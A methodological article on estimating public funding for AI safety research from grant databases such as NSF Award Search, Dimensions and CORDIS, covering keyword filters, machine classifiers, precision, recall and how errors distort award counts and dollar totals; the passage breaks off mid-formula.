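# Finding AI safety awards in grant databases with keyword lists and machine learning

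## What grant records contain and how a search is scored

Public research funders publish records of the projects they pay for, and these records are the usual starting point for estimating how much public money goes to AI safety research. The databases have no reliable label for the topic, so analysts look for safety awards by their wording. Some analysts flag every record that contains a word or phrase from a keyword list. Others train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which texts belong to a topic, or have people or language models read the texts. All of these methods include some awards unrelated to AI safety and miss some that are relevant. A published total is of little use without a rough idea of how often each kind of mistake occurs.

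Here, AI safety research means research that aims to keep AI systems from causing harm through failure or unintended behaviour. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took a similar view in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a now-closed call for proposals that tied safety to robustness in extreme events and to monitoring for anomalous and unsafe behaviour. Narrower definitions cover only the control of very capable systems, such as the oversight of AI with superhuman capabilities, which is one of the aims in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. Broader definitions include fairness, privacy, security and the reliability of robots and cars, and can add many more awards to the count.

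### One award record

The table gives the main fields in NSF's record of *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control*, an award under CAREER, NSF's programme for early-career faculty.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | CAREER: Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control |
| Award number | 2442948 |
| Recipient | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Principal investigator | Yorie Nakahira |
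| Programmes | Control systems and applications; CAREER; probability; control systems; robotics; learning and intelligent systems |
| Period | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2030 |
| Amount | $500,000 estimated total; $500,000 obligated |
| Abstract | A description of research on risk in autonomous systems that operate around people |

The award abstract is a short public description of the project, and usually the longest text in a grant database. In this one, Nakahira argues that current methods of measuring risk assume familiar data and an observable system state, and that these assumptions often fail in practice. Controllers that ignore how people adapt to them can also provoke aggressive behaviour. The project aims to find lasting assurances against such risks. This is AI safety research on a broad definition, but doubtful on a narrow one, because the "alignment" in the title seems to concern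 how people perceive and react to a machine's risks, which is a control engineering question.

NSF's published list of the fields in its award data runs from the recipient's postcode to the programme officer's name, and none of the fields marks an award as safety research. Programme labels are a poor substitute. *NSF Awards*, by the data vendor AI Analytics, points out that programmes are administrative categories, and that a machine learning study may be funded by a computing, statistics, neuroscience or engineering programme. A search for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme would find the awards NSF made under it but miss Nakahira's. Searches by programme code over several years also need to account for a change in April 2024, when NSF lengthened its codes from four digits to six (NSF, 2025).

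The largest omission is the proposal, a long document in which researchers explain what they will do and why. According to NSF's *Award Search Overview*, proposals are the confidential property of the organisations that submit them, and the public gets only the abstracts. An earlier NSF help page advised people who wanted a proposal to ask the investigator, which is practical for a dozen doubtful cases but not for thousands. In Hugging Face's *nsf awards*, a copy of NSF's data, the longest abstracts run to about 10,000 characters, so the evidence for a label is at most a few pages written for the public.

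One project can also have more than one award record. Augusta University's record for *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* shows an award of $270,913, from December 2023 to November 2026, for methods of checking the safety of systems such as self-driving cars. When NSF announced the first 11 projects of its safety programme, it listed this one as joint work by Augusta and the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. Another project in the programme, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, has award number 2415478 in slides by Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) and 2415479 in NSF's record. Counting each university once per project, the 11 announced projects have 18 partners. If each partner held its own award, an analyst counting records would report 18 projects instead of 11.

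### The databases and their search boxes

NSF Award Search covers awards since 1989. *NSF.gov Award Search* (Yee and Koka, 2024) reports that NSF adds more than 12,000 a year. CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of EU-funded research projects, adds its own subject labels. Dimensions, a commercial database from Digital Science, also adds its own labels. It gathers grants from many funders in many countries and links them to publications and patents. Gateway to Research holds the projects of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder.

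The same keyword list can return quite different sets of awards because not all of these databases process queries in the same way. In NSF's simple search, double quotation marks search for an exact phrase. AND requires both terms, OR accepts either, and NOT removes every award that contains the term after it. These operators work only in capitals, and the search engine ignores lower-case "and", "the" and "of". An asterisk stands for any ending, so "align*" finds "aligned" and "alignment", but it also returns projects about aligning mirrors or DNA sequences.

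NSF does not state how its award search treats several words entered without quotation marks or operators. An older NSF help page and the University of North Carolina's guide *NSF Award Search* both describe a search that returned awards containing all of the entered terms, but NSF has since rebuilt the system. In UKRI's search, an unquoted phrase matches any record that contains at least one of its words, according to UKRI's *Search API*. NSF's *Search Tips* also describes an any-word rule, but it covers NSF's separate search for funding opportunities, not the award search.

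The Augusta award's title and abstract contain "safety" many times but never "AI". A search of that text for the exact phrase "AI safety" misses the award, as does a search that requires both words anywhere. A search that accepts either word finds it, along with every award on food safety or mine safety. Excluding words can also remove relevant awards. For example, a search for "safety NOT vehicles", meant to keep out road engineering, would miss the Augusta award because its abstract names autonomous vehicles as one of its uses.

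NSF's instructions for programmers recommend double quotation marks around phrases, but the sample query for artificial intelligence in Yee and Koka's slides has none, so it isn't safe to copy NSF's own examples. The simple search covers names and institutions as well as titles and abstracts, so any award to the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence will match "artificial intelligence", whatever its subject.

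NSF's search counts results accurately only up to 3,000, and a user can export no more than that at once. For large searches, it is better to download the complete files, which NSF offers by fiscal year, and run the keyword list over the titles and abstracts with one's own code. The matching rule is then explicit, and other people can repeat the search.

### From records to a total

Most counts follow the same sequence. An AI filter selects the AI awards, and a safety tag then marks some of those as safety research. People check all or a sample of the results by hand coding, which means reading records and assigning them to categories by written rules. Finally, the analyst counts the remaining awards and adds up their amounts.

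The AI filter comes before the safety tag because "safety", "robustness" and "alignment" are also common words in medicine, civil engineering and genetics. But an award that fails the AI filter never receives the safety tag, even if it is plainly about safety. For example, the Augusta abstract describes "learning-enabled" systems and mentions a deep neural network once, but it contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning". An AI filter that searched only for those two phrases would exclude this award, even though it comes from NSF's own AI safety programme.

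### Precision, recall and the error in a count

To score a search, an analyst needs a reference set, which is a group of records with trusted labels, usually assigned by hand. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 AI awards include 100 safety awards, and a search flags 120 awards, 60 of which are safety awards.

| | Safety awards | Other AI awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 120 |
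| Not flagged | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged records that belong to the topic, here 60 of 120, or 50%. Recall is the share of records on the topic that the search flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The base rate is the share of all records in the collection that belong to the topic, here 10%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is about 55% for the search in the table. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A search that flagged all 1,000 awards would be useless, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Its F1 would be 18%, but the ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 55%, which would make it look as good as the search in the table.

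Accuracy, the share of all records labeled correctly, is a bad measure for a topic this rare. The search in the table labels 900 of the 1,000 awards correctly, or 90%, but a search that flagged nothing would also score 90%.

The count of 120 is 20% too high, and the size of that error follows from precision and recall alone. Write T for the true number of safety awards and F for the number flagged. The number of correct flags is P × F, since precision is the correct share of what the search flags. It is also R × T, since recall is the share of the true awards that the search finds. Setting the two equal gives

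F = T × R / P

or, in the example, 100 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 120. The false flags and the missed awards pull the total in opposite directions. Whenever precision equals recall they cancel exactly, however low both are. A search with 30% for each would report 100 safety awards, the right number, on a list where 70 entries were wrong and from which 70 real safety awards were missing.

Losing safety awards at the AI filter can make the total look more accurate even as recall falls. Suppose the filter had already removed 25 safety awards before the 1,000 reached the safety tag. The true number is then 125, and recall over the whole sequence falls from 60% to 48%. The total of 120 is now only 4% too low, although half the awards on the list are still wrong.

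The formula can also be rearranged as T = F × P / R, so an analyst who knows precision and recall can correct a count without repairing the list. Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a sample of the flagged awards. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed awards lie among the unflagged ones, and the correction is sensitive to it. If recall in the example were 40% instead of 60%, the same 120 flags at the same precision would imply 150 safety awards instead of 100. To measure growth over time, an analyst only needs the ratio R / P to stay constant, even if every year's count is wrong. If the ratio changes, the count can rise or fall with no change in the research.

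Precision depends on the base rate, so a figure measured on one collection may not hold for another. The search in the table wrongly flags 60 of the 900 other awards, or one in 15. If only 10 of 1,000 awards concerned safety, a search with the same recall and the same rate of false flags would flag 6 awards correctly and 66 wrongly. Precision would drop from 50% to 8%, and the 72 flagged awards would be about seven times the true number. This is a reason to use an AI filter, and to distrust a precision figure from a collection richer in safety awards than the one being searched.

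All of these scores are calculated as if the reference set were correct, but people who read the same abstract do not always agree. Intercoder agreement is how often two people who code the same record independently give it the same label. For a rare topic, this figure can be high by chance alone. Two people who each labelled a random 10% of awards as safety research would agree on 82% of them, mostly on the awards that neither picked. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved. If they agreed on 91% of records, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Where coders often disagree about an award like Nakahira's, a difference of a few points in F1 between two searches may only reflect whose labels went into the reference set.

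### Counts and sums of money

Because awards differ so much in size, a search can get the number of awards nearly right and the total money badly wrong, or the reverse. In the example, suppose every award is worth $500,000 except one safety award of $50 million, so the true safety total is $99.5 million. Precision, recall and the count are the same whether or not the large award is among the 60 correct flags, but the dollar total changes. If the search misses the large award, its 120 flagged awards total $60 million, which is 40% too low even though the count is 20% too high. If it flags the large award, the total is $109.5 million, which is 10% too high.

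NSF's real awards are at least as uneven, with single awards of up to $1.83 billion in the Hugging Face copy. The 11 projects in the safety announcement totalled $10.9 million. NSF separately gave $9 million to Northeastern University for a platform on which researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. Many people would call that safety research, and many would call it infrastructure or basic science. Adding it to the 11 raises the count by 9% and the sum by 83%. In such a case, a careful reader's judgement on one award affects the total funding more than the whole keyword list does. At the other extreme, NSF's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, the governing agreement for a large AI project, is recorded at $1, so it raises the count of AI awards by one but barely changes the sum.

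Award totals can mislead even when the list of awards is perfect. Obligated money is what NSF has committed so far, and the estimated total is what it intends to commit over the life of the award. The two agree for Nakahira's award, but they can differ for continuing grants, where NSF commits money for an initial period, usually a year, and states that it intends to add more. A sum of obligated amounts will then understate the most recent awards. The recorded amounts can also differ from what the public paid. For a joint programme on fairness, NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the published budgets leave out Amazon's share. For the safety programme, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF, for NSF to pass on to research projects. If the award amounts include that money, a sum over the programme's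 records overstates what the government spent on AI safety.

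## The OECD's key-term list for finding AI projects

An AI filter of only two phrases will exclude awards like Augusta's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, developed a more careful way to build a filter. In *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) compiled a list of AI terms and used it to find AI projects in 13 public funding databases from eight countries and the EU. The study was a proof of concept for Fundstat, an OECD initiative that uses the text of project records to analyse government research funding.

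Until then, analysts had mostly tracked AI research through publications and patents. No comprehensive method existed for comparing AI research funding between countries, according to the OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, the project team's summary of its work. The study's totals stop at 2019, but its procedure is still a useful model for the first step in counting AI safety awards, even though the team was looking for AI research of every kind.

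The team defined AI projects broadly, including both those that create or develop AI tools and those that use available tools to contribute something new to another field, such as medicine. A count of AI safety awards needs a similarly broad filter, because medical or transport programmes may fund research on the safety of AI systems used in medicine or driving.

### Building the list

The team began with two existing lists. One came from the Medical Subject Headings, a vocabulary that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) maintains, and the other from an influential research paper on measuring AI. To find terms that both lists lacked, the team used word2vec, a program that learns from a large body of text to represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is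 the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the words have little to do with each other. The team compared the words in AI journals with the terms on its starting list, took the closest ones as candidates and removed those that were too ambiguous. It then repeated this process on the text of the funding databases, which could find terms that applicants use but journal authors don't.

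Word2vec finds words that occur in similar contexts, but these words often differ in meaning. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, used a similar method to find AI papers about COVID-19. Its results included "convolutional neural", part of the name of a common type of image-recognition network, but also "optimization algorithm". Engineers use optimisation algorithms to plan train timetables and design bridges, so a list containing that term would flag a lot of ordinary engineering. Standard word2vec also gives each term a single vector, however many meanings the term has, so it can't distinguish the neural networks in a computer from those in a brain.

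Someone therefore has to prune the candidate terms, and people make different choices. *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022), which searched for AI research papers, also drew on the Medical Subject Headings. It kept "machine learning" and "natural language processing" but dropped "robotics", "expert systems", "fuzzy logic" and "knowledge bases", because they were not specific to AI and would have lowered precision. By contrast, *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) searched patents with a list from Cockburn and colleagues in which robotics is one of three main branches of AI. Both choices are defensible, but a filter without robotics terms could miss an award for research on robots that work safely around people.

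Last, the OECD team divided its terms into core terms, which point clearly to AI, and non-core terms, which also have other meanings. "Machine learning" and "computer vision" are core terms, and "neural network" is non-core. The filter accepts a project if its abstract contains at least one core term or at least two non-core terms.

The second condition removes many false hits. Suppose that two ambiguous terms each appear in 2% of 100,000 abstracts unrelated to AI, independently of each other. A filter that required only one of the terms would wrongly accept 3,960 of these abstracts, while one that required both would accept 40. Real terms are not independent, though. "Pattern recognition" is a standard phrase in immunology as well as in AI, so if it were also a non-core term, a project on how the immune system affects biological neural networks could pass the filter without involving AI.

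The rule can also exclude real AI projects. Augusta's abstract mentions a deep neural network only once, so the rule excludes it unless "deep neural network" is a core term on the list or the abstract contains another term from the list.

Several of the 13 databases come from countries where researchers often write in languages other than English. Project descriptions in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, are mostly in Japanese, so an English list will match little of their text. An analyst can translate the terms, but must then find all the expressions Japanese researchers use for each one. The analyst can also translate the records, but a translation program may replace a technical term with an everyday phrase that isn't on the list. Recall will probably vary by language either way, so part of any difference between two countries' results may come from the translation.

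Some funders also keep their project records confidential. The OECD sends these funders its code, and they run it themselves and return results such as the number of projects that contain key terms. This lets the OECD include data it couldn't otherwise get, but outsiders who see only the counts can't check the flagged projects for false hits.

### The funding totals and how they depend on the list

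With this list, the team found that AI-related funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019, a 17-fold increase. The OECD says this slightly overstates the growth, because some of the databases had no data for part of the period. Among the nine sources with data for a common period, funding rose about fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. The annual growth rates are similar, at about 17% over the 18 years and 15% over the ten. These sums are in current prices, as Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) pointed out, so some of the growth is inflation.

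NIH and NSF account for more than three quarters of the AI funding the team found over the period. The total therefore depends mainly on how well the list works on American abstracts, many of them medical, where "neural network" is especially likely to refer to a brain. Frequent errors on Japanese or Spanish text would distort the comparison between countries but hardly change the total.

A different list would have given a different total. The formula for counts, F = T × R / P, also holds for sums of money if the errors fall evenly on large and small awards. The best evidence on realistic recall and precision comes from searches of research papers. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) estimated a precision of about 83% from a reading of 100 randomly chosen papers that contained at least one AI term. Because the sample was small, the true precision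 could easily be anywhere from 75% to 90%. The paper also estimated a recall of about 87%, based on a further check that found 12 papers the method appeared to have missed.

If the OECD's list did equally well on grants, its 2019 total would be about 5% too high, and the true figure would be about $3.4 billion. A much shorter list would change the result far more. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) found that a search for "artificial intelligence" alone misses most of the AI articles in Web of Science, a large index of research papers. A search that missed more than half of that $3.4 billion and made no false hits would give a total below $1.7 billion. The loss may be smaller for grants, because researchers write award abstracts for the public and may be more willing to use the general term.

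A longer list of terms is not always better. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* compared its own search strategy with three earlier ones and judged the earlier ones either too narrow or too broad. The strategy's developers had an obvious interest in that result, but the problem they describe is real, because each added term can bring in unrelated awards as well as ones the search had missed.

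The choice of terms affects measured growth as well as the measured level. *Oil & Water?* (2024), a study of the spread of AI through the sciences, notes that AI research from the mid-20th century through the 1980s, which relied on logic and explicit rules, had a very different vocabulary from today's work on neural networks. A list of mainly modern terms will miss any research of the older kind that still received grants in 2001. If recall was 60% in 2001 and 87% in 2019, with the same precision in both years, the true increase was 12-fold, not the measured 17-fold.

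The Fundstat results can't be broken down to show how much went to safety. The team sorted the AI projects with topic modelling, a statistical method that groups documents by the words they share, and arranged the 21 topics under five themes. The themes were general techniques, fields such as computer vision, medical applications, other applications, and "prerequisites and impact", which includes education and social impact. Some safety projects may be in the last theme, but others would be under techniques or applications. A later OECD paper, *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, applies a trained classifier to Fundstat records, but it tags them by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, not by AI.

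### False hits in US grant announcements

A later search of US grant documents returned many irrelevant matches. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) studied how federal agencies govern the use of AI by the organisations they fund. They searched 40,514 notices of funding opportunity posted on Grants.gov between 2009 and 2024. Agencies use these notices to invite applications and set out the rules. The 13 keywords came from definitions in two White House memos on AI and included "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "foundation model" and "model weight". The search found 633 notices, and after reading the matches, Bateyko and Levy kept 407 (64%).

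The 226 rejected notices posed a different problem from the ambiguity that the OECD's non-core terms are meant to handle. In the examples that Bateyko and Levy give, the keyword did refer to AI, but it had no bearing on what the agency was funding. Some notices mentioned "machine learning" only in a standard appendix that agencies attach to many documents. Others mentioned AI that a third party used. Requiring a second keyword wouldn't reliably remove such notices, since an appendix that mentions machine learning may well mention artificial intelligence too.

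The notices that remained were a mixed group.

| Role of AI in the notice | Notices | Share of the 633 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of research | 124 | 20% |
| Suggested tool for another goal | 109 | 17% |
| Subject of education or training | 108 | 17% |
| Tool to be built or used as a main result | 60 | 9% |
| Reason to work with industry | 6 | 1% |
| None (rejected) | 226 | 36% |

The search's precision therefore depends on what the analyst wants to count. It is 64% for notices in which AI plays any real part, but between 20% and 29% for notices that fund AI research, depending on whether building a tool counts as research. Some of the notices mention AI to exclude it from funding. In 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency announced a water pollution programme that would not fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning. A keyword search can't distinguish that notice from one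 that offers money for machine learning.

The 64% does not carry over directly to award records. A notice of funding opportunity is long and includes rules, background and attachments, while an award abstract is short and mostly describes the project, so it has less room for stray mentions. NSF and NIH, the two largest American funders in the OECD's study, are also missing from the notices, probably because they post theirs on their own websites. However, searching only short texts can miss relevant material, since Bateyko and Levy found that the full notices mentioned AI in ways that the summaries on Grants.gov and the related spending records did not show.

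The manual review also covered only the 633 matches, so it measures precision but not recall. If 1% of the 39,881 unflagged notices involved AI, the search missed about 400, nearly as many as Bateyko and Levy kept, and its recall was about 50%. They acknowledge that their keywords don't cover all AI terminology. For instance, they left out "large language model", but found that notices with such specific terms often also contained "artificial intelligence".

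### How losses multiply across two steps

A total for safety research depends on both the AI filter and the safety tag, while a total for AI funding depends only on the filter. If the filter passes 90% of safety awards and the tag recognises 80% of those, overall recall is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, although neither step seems especially poor on its own. Recall falls further if people wrongly reject safety awards during the final check.

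The multiplication is exact if the analyst measured the 80% on awards that had already passed the filter. If both figures come from tests on all safety awards, it is exact only if the errors are independent. In the worst case, the filter misses 10 awards and the tag misses 20 different ones, which leaves 70 of 100. In the best case, the filter's 10 misses are among the tag's 20, which leaves 80. Some overlap is likely, because a vague abstract may lack both AI terms and safety terms.

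A more serious problem is that the 90% has to be the filter's recall on safety awards, but most tests measure recall on AI research in general, of which safety is a small part. A filter could find 90% of AI awards but only 60% of safety awards, and the filter and the same safety tag together would then find only 48% of safety awards. This would barely change the result of a test on all AI awards. If 1% of AI awards concerned safety, a fall in the filter's recall on them from 90% to 60% would lower its recall on all AI awards by 0.3 percentage points.

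The second step can still remove false hits. If the AI filter lets in a project on nerve cells, the safety tag will usually reject it, whereas a safety award that the filter misses is lost for good. It therefore makes sense to build the first step for high recall and leave more of the precision to the second. The developers of the search in *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* planned to classify the results afterwards, so they kept a keyword whenever they were unsure whether it would find more AI articles. The OECD team needed to keep false hits down because it reported the output of its filter as a total. An analyst who reuses a list like the OECD's as the first step of a safety count may want to restore some of the pruned terms.

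The filter can't be broadened indefinitely. If it accepts any award containing "control" or "robust", safety awards will be very rare among the results, so the safety tag will be less precise.

### Safety research written without AI terms

An AI filter probably misses some kinds of safety research more than others. Work on large language models will nearly always pass because it is hard to describe without AI terms, while researchers in older engineering fields can describe closely related problems in other words.

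Formal verification is one such field. Its researchers try to prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification, for example that the software steering a drone never commands a turn that would make it stall. Their abstracts may contain terms such as "hybrid systems", "reachability analysis" (calculating every state a system could get into) and "safety guarantees". Control theory, the study of how to keep a changing system within chosen limits, has its own terms, such as "barrier functions" and "stability under uncertainty". When the system contains a learned component, many people would call the work AI safety research, but researchers may describe that component in the abstract as a "data-driven controller" or an "autonomous system". None of Bateyko and Levy's 13 keywords concerns verification or control, and "neural network" is not on the list. A search for general terms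 often caught notices about language models, but it can't be relied on to catch these abstracts, which may not contain any of those terms.

Such gaps change the apparent make-up of the field as well as its size. Suppose 70 of 100 safety awards use the vocabulary of machine learning and 30 use that of verification and control, and the AI filter passes 97% of the first group and 40% of the second. About 80 awards pass the filter and reach the safety tag. Verification and control awards make up 30% of the original 100 but only 15% of these 80. Because the filter has removed most of them, an analyst might conclude that the funder neglects this work.

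Adding "formal verification" and "control theory" as core terms would recover many of these awards, but also bring in projects on computer chips, power grids and chemical plants that don't involve AI. A compromise is to treat "formal verification", "autonomous" and "data-driven" as non-core terms, under the OECD's rule for ambiguous terms, so that an abstract needs two of them to pass. This would let through a project to verify a data-driven controller but usually exclude one to verify a chip. "Learning-enabled", which appears in the Augusta abstract and in the name of NSF's safety programme, is specific enough to try as a core term, although it could also match projects on education.

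Other cases depend on definitions, and no choice of key terms will settle them. A method for proving that an aircraft's controller is safe may involve no machine learning when the award begins but later become a standard way to check controllers that learn. The award counts if the definition includes the foundations of safe autonomy, but not if it is limited to research on AI systems. Researchers often don't say in the abstract which use they have in mind.

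## Subject labels in Dimensions and CORDIS

Dimensions and CORDIS assign subject labels to projects by machine, and an analyst can use these labels instead of writing a term list. Dimensions has no label for AI safety, and CORDIS doesn't appear to have one, so their labels can serve as the AI filter but not as the safety tag.

### How Dimensions labels grants

Digital Science collects the grant records in Dimensions from various public sites, as Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) explain in *Spurring Science*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Digital Science's software identifies the funder and recipient in each record, then assigns the grant to one or more fields of research.

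The fields come from the standard research classification of Australia and New Zealand, which has two-digit divisions, four-digit groups and six-digit fields. Dimensions applies only the two- and four-digit codes, because it had too few examples to assign the six-digit ones reliably. That leaves 22 divisions and 171 groups, according to the help page *What is the background behind the Fields of Research (FoR) classification system?*

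*Recategorising research* (2022), by employees of Digital Science, describes how the company trained its classifier. The team began with about 60,000 Australian grants that people had coded by hand. These were too few and reflected Australian priorities, so the team turned to research papers. It gave each paper that came out of a coded grant the same code as the grant, which produced almost 440,000 paper-code pairs. To remove bad pairs, the team kept a pair only if the paper's cluster of related papers held more than 1% of the papers that already had the code. Further examples came from journals with a field's name in their title and from Australian universities that had coded their own papers. For 42 of the four-digit groups, none of this worked well enough, so the team wrote search terms to find examples, and the machine-assigned labels therefore still depend in part on keyword lists.

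The classifier gives each word or short phrase in a text a weight. In the usual form of this method, the weight is

w = n × log(N / d)

where n is the number of times the term appears in the text, N is the number of documents in the collection and d is the number that contain the term. With natural logarithms, a word found in half of all documents gets a weight of 0.7 per appearance, and a word found in one document in 1,000 gets 6.9. The classifier then multiplies each weight by a coefficient it has learned for the field and adds up the results. The fields with the highest scores supply the labels.

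The main advantage of this method over a keyword list is that it doesn't depend on any single term. Even the Augusta award could get an AI label if enough of its words are common in AI papers. But it could also be labeled only as control engineering, and an outsider would find it hard to say why.

The classifier's accuracy on grants is uncertain. *Recategorising research* has no detailed analysis of precision and recall. The team tested the classifier on held-out parts of its training set, but that set consists mostly of papers, which are longer than award abstracts and use different language. In 2022, 67.8% of the 6.27 million grants in Dimensions had a field label. If AI grants were as likely as others to lack one, a filter that relied on the labels would have a recall of at most 68%. However, many of the unlabelled records probably contain very little text, and a keyword list would miss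 AI grants among those too.

Griffith University's *ANZSRC 2020 Fields of Research Codes* lists the four-digit groups. Five of them come closest to AI safety.

| Group | Safety research it might include |
|---|---|
| 4602 Artificial intelligence | Planning and reasoning by autonomous systems |
| 4604 Cybersecurity and privacy | Attacks on AI models and defences against them |
| 4608 Human-centred computing | Fairness and human oversight |
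| 4611 Machine learning | Robustness and interpretability |
| 4612 Software engineering | Testing and formal verification |

All five consist mostly of other work. The full classification has some closer matches at the six-digit level, including "adversarial machine learning" and a field for the fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems, but Dimensions omits that level.

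### Georgetown's count of US AI grants

Schoeberl and Dohmen used the Dimensions labels to study 235,692 competitive grants that 45 US federal agencies awarded between January 2017 and May 2023. Competitive grants pay for specific research projects, unlike block grants, which provide large sums for broad purposes. Schoeberl and Dohmen counted a grant as AI if Dimensions had placed it in the field "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". This gave 19,459 AI grants, or 8% of the total, at a fairly steady rate of about 3,200 a year.

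That field's name comes from the 2008 version of the classification. The 2020 version has separate groups for artificial intelligence, machine learning, and computer vision, so anyone who repeats the count with current labels has to decide which groups to combine. The older field also includes image processing that involves no AI, such as correcting distortion in satellite photographs. This may help explain why the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses such images, gave more than 30% of its grants to "AI".

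At NIH the share was only 2%. A list like the OECD's, which is meant to include medical projects that use AI, might well give a higher figure. An abstract on using machine learning to read heart scans shares most of its words with cardiology abstracts, so the classifier may label it as cardiology. The count could miss research on the safety of medical AI for the same reason.

The main limitation Schoeberl and Dohmen name is that agencies report their grants in very different ways. The original data listed 64 funders, from whole departments to single offices, and the researchers needed expert advice to reduce these to 45 comparable agencies. Some grants were listed only under the Department of Defense, which does not award competitive grants itself, so they left these in a miscellaneous category. Uneven reporting could also affect the AI labels, since a record with little text may get no label.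 Two agencies' AI shares may therefore differ partly because one publishes more about its grants than the other.

Before the analysis, the Georgetown team read the titles and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen grants and found that the fields largely fitted, but the brief gives no error rate. Such a sample provides little information about a label that few grants have. It would contain about 17 AI grants, and even if all 17 were correct, the label's true precision could be as low as 84% at the 95% confidence level. If the team found no missed AI grants among the other 183, the full collection could still contain about 3,500. A better check would sample the AI grants and the rest separately.

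Schoeberl and Dohmen could not break their AI grants down by topic, and they call for research on what agencies fund within AI. To count safety grants, someone would have to apply a keyword list or another classifier to the abstracts of the 19,459 grants.

### EuroSciVoc labels in CORDIS

CORDIS labels projects with the European Science Vocabulary, or EuroSciVoc, a multilingual tree of more than 1,000 scientific fields that grew out of an OECD classification. CORDIS's *Semi-Automatic Project Classification* explains how the software chooses the labels:

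1. It gathers the project's texts and removes formatting codes, extra spaces and other clutter.
2. It identifies the broad scientific domain.
3. It picks out keywords and combinations of words.
4. It weights the keywords and domains by a set of rules and ranks the possible categories.
5. It uses further rules, and the structure of the tree, to select the categories with the highest combined scores.
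6. From those above a minimum score, it recommends up to five.

The texts include the title, the objectives, summaries of progress and keywords from earlier rounds of classification. A project that has just started has no progress summaries, so its labels depend on less evidence than those of a finished one. The limit of five labels could also matter for safety research that crosses disciplines. For example, the labels for a project on the law, ethics and engineering of medical AI might all be for subjects other than safety.

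People check only some of the labels. CORDIS encourages project members and the journalists who write about projects to verify them, and registered users can suggest new ones. A green badge on a project's page marks a classification that a person has validated. CORDIS processes more than 400 projects a month, says it can't validate them all quickly, and does not guarantee accuracy. An analyst could compare the error rates of badged and unbadged projects, though the badged ones may be unusual because they include projects that journalists wrote about.

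Most of EuroSciVoc's AI labels are for techniques, such as machine learning and deep learning. AI safety, robustness and trustworthiness don't appear to have labels, but the vocabulary changes, so the current list is worth checking. Computer security has a label, but it covers encryption and network protection as well as attacks on AI models. CORDIS acknowledges that EuroSciVoc's scope and level of detail limit the system.

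### The European Research Council's AI projects

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, identified its own AI projects without relying on EuroSciVoc. Its *Foresight* (2023) describes how staff searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 14,829 projects from an internal database for AI terms, which produced about 1,453 hits. They added projects that scientific and ethics officers knew of, and others from the ERC's internal classification. They then rechecked the projects against abstracts, results and grant agreements, which left 1,046.

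At most 1,046 of the 1,453 hits stayed on the list, and fewer did if any of the added projects also stayed. The precision of the keyword search was therefore roughly 72% at most, unless many projects were dropped for other reasons, such as a change in grant status. Recall is unknown, and the ERC warns that the list is not exhaustive.

The ERC's 2024 portfolio report, *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence*, covers 1,048 projects with a total budget of about €2 billion. These make up about 7% of all projects the ERC funded between 2007 and 2022. The report includes projects that develop AI, use it or study its effects, so it can count a historian's project that uses AI to read old handwriting as well as a computer scientist's project to design new algorithms. This broad scope is useful for the first step of a safety count, but it makes the €2 billion a poor measure of spending on AI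 as a field.

A later ERC report, *ERC Frontier Research for Artificial Intelligence in Health*, shows how to find a narrower topic within such a list. Nascimento, El Mjiyad and colleagues (2026) searched the AI projects for health terms drawn from policy documents and linked projects to the topic by hand. They found 238 projects worth €450 million. The same procedure would work for safety, but only ERC staff could repeat it in full, because the researchers checked grant agreements as well as public abstracts.

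### Open Future's search for EU AI spending

Open Future, a European digital policy organisation, has tried to trace EU spending on AI. In *Putting money where your mouth is?*, Warso and Baumgartner (2025) combined each project's EuroSciVoc labels with the keywords on its CORDIS page. The data covered €36.8 billion that Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, had allocated by September 2024. They sorted the most common keywords into categories such as "AI", "Trust" and "Security", then used a program to match the rest to those categories.

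The program first looked for exact matches, then for a category's terms inside longer keywords. It ignored terms of fewer than four letters when searching inside a word, because "AI" occurs in "container". The rule would still let "trust" match "antitrust". If neither method worked, the program compared meanings in a dictionary arranged as a tree, using the formula

similarity = 2c / (a + b)

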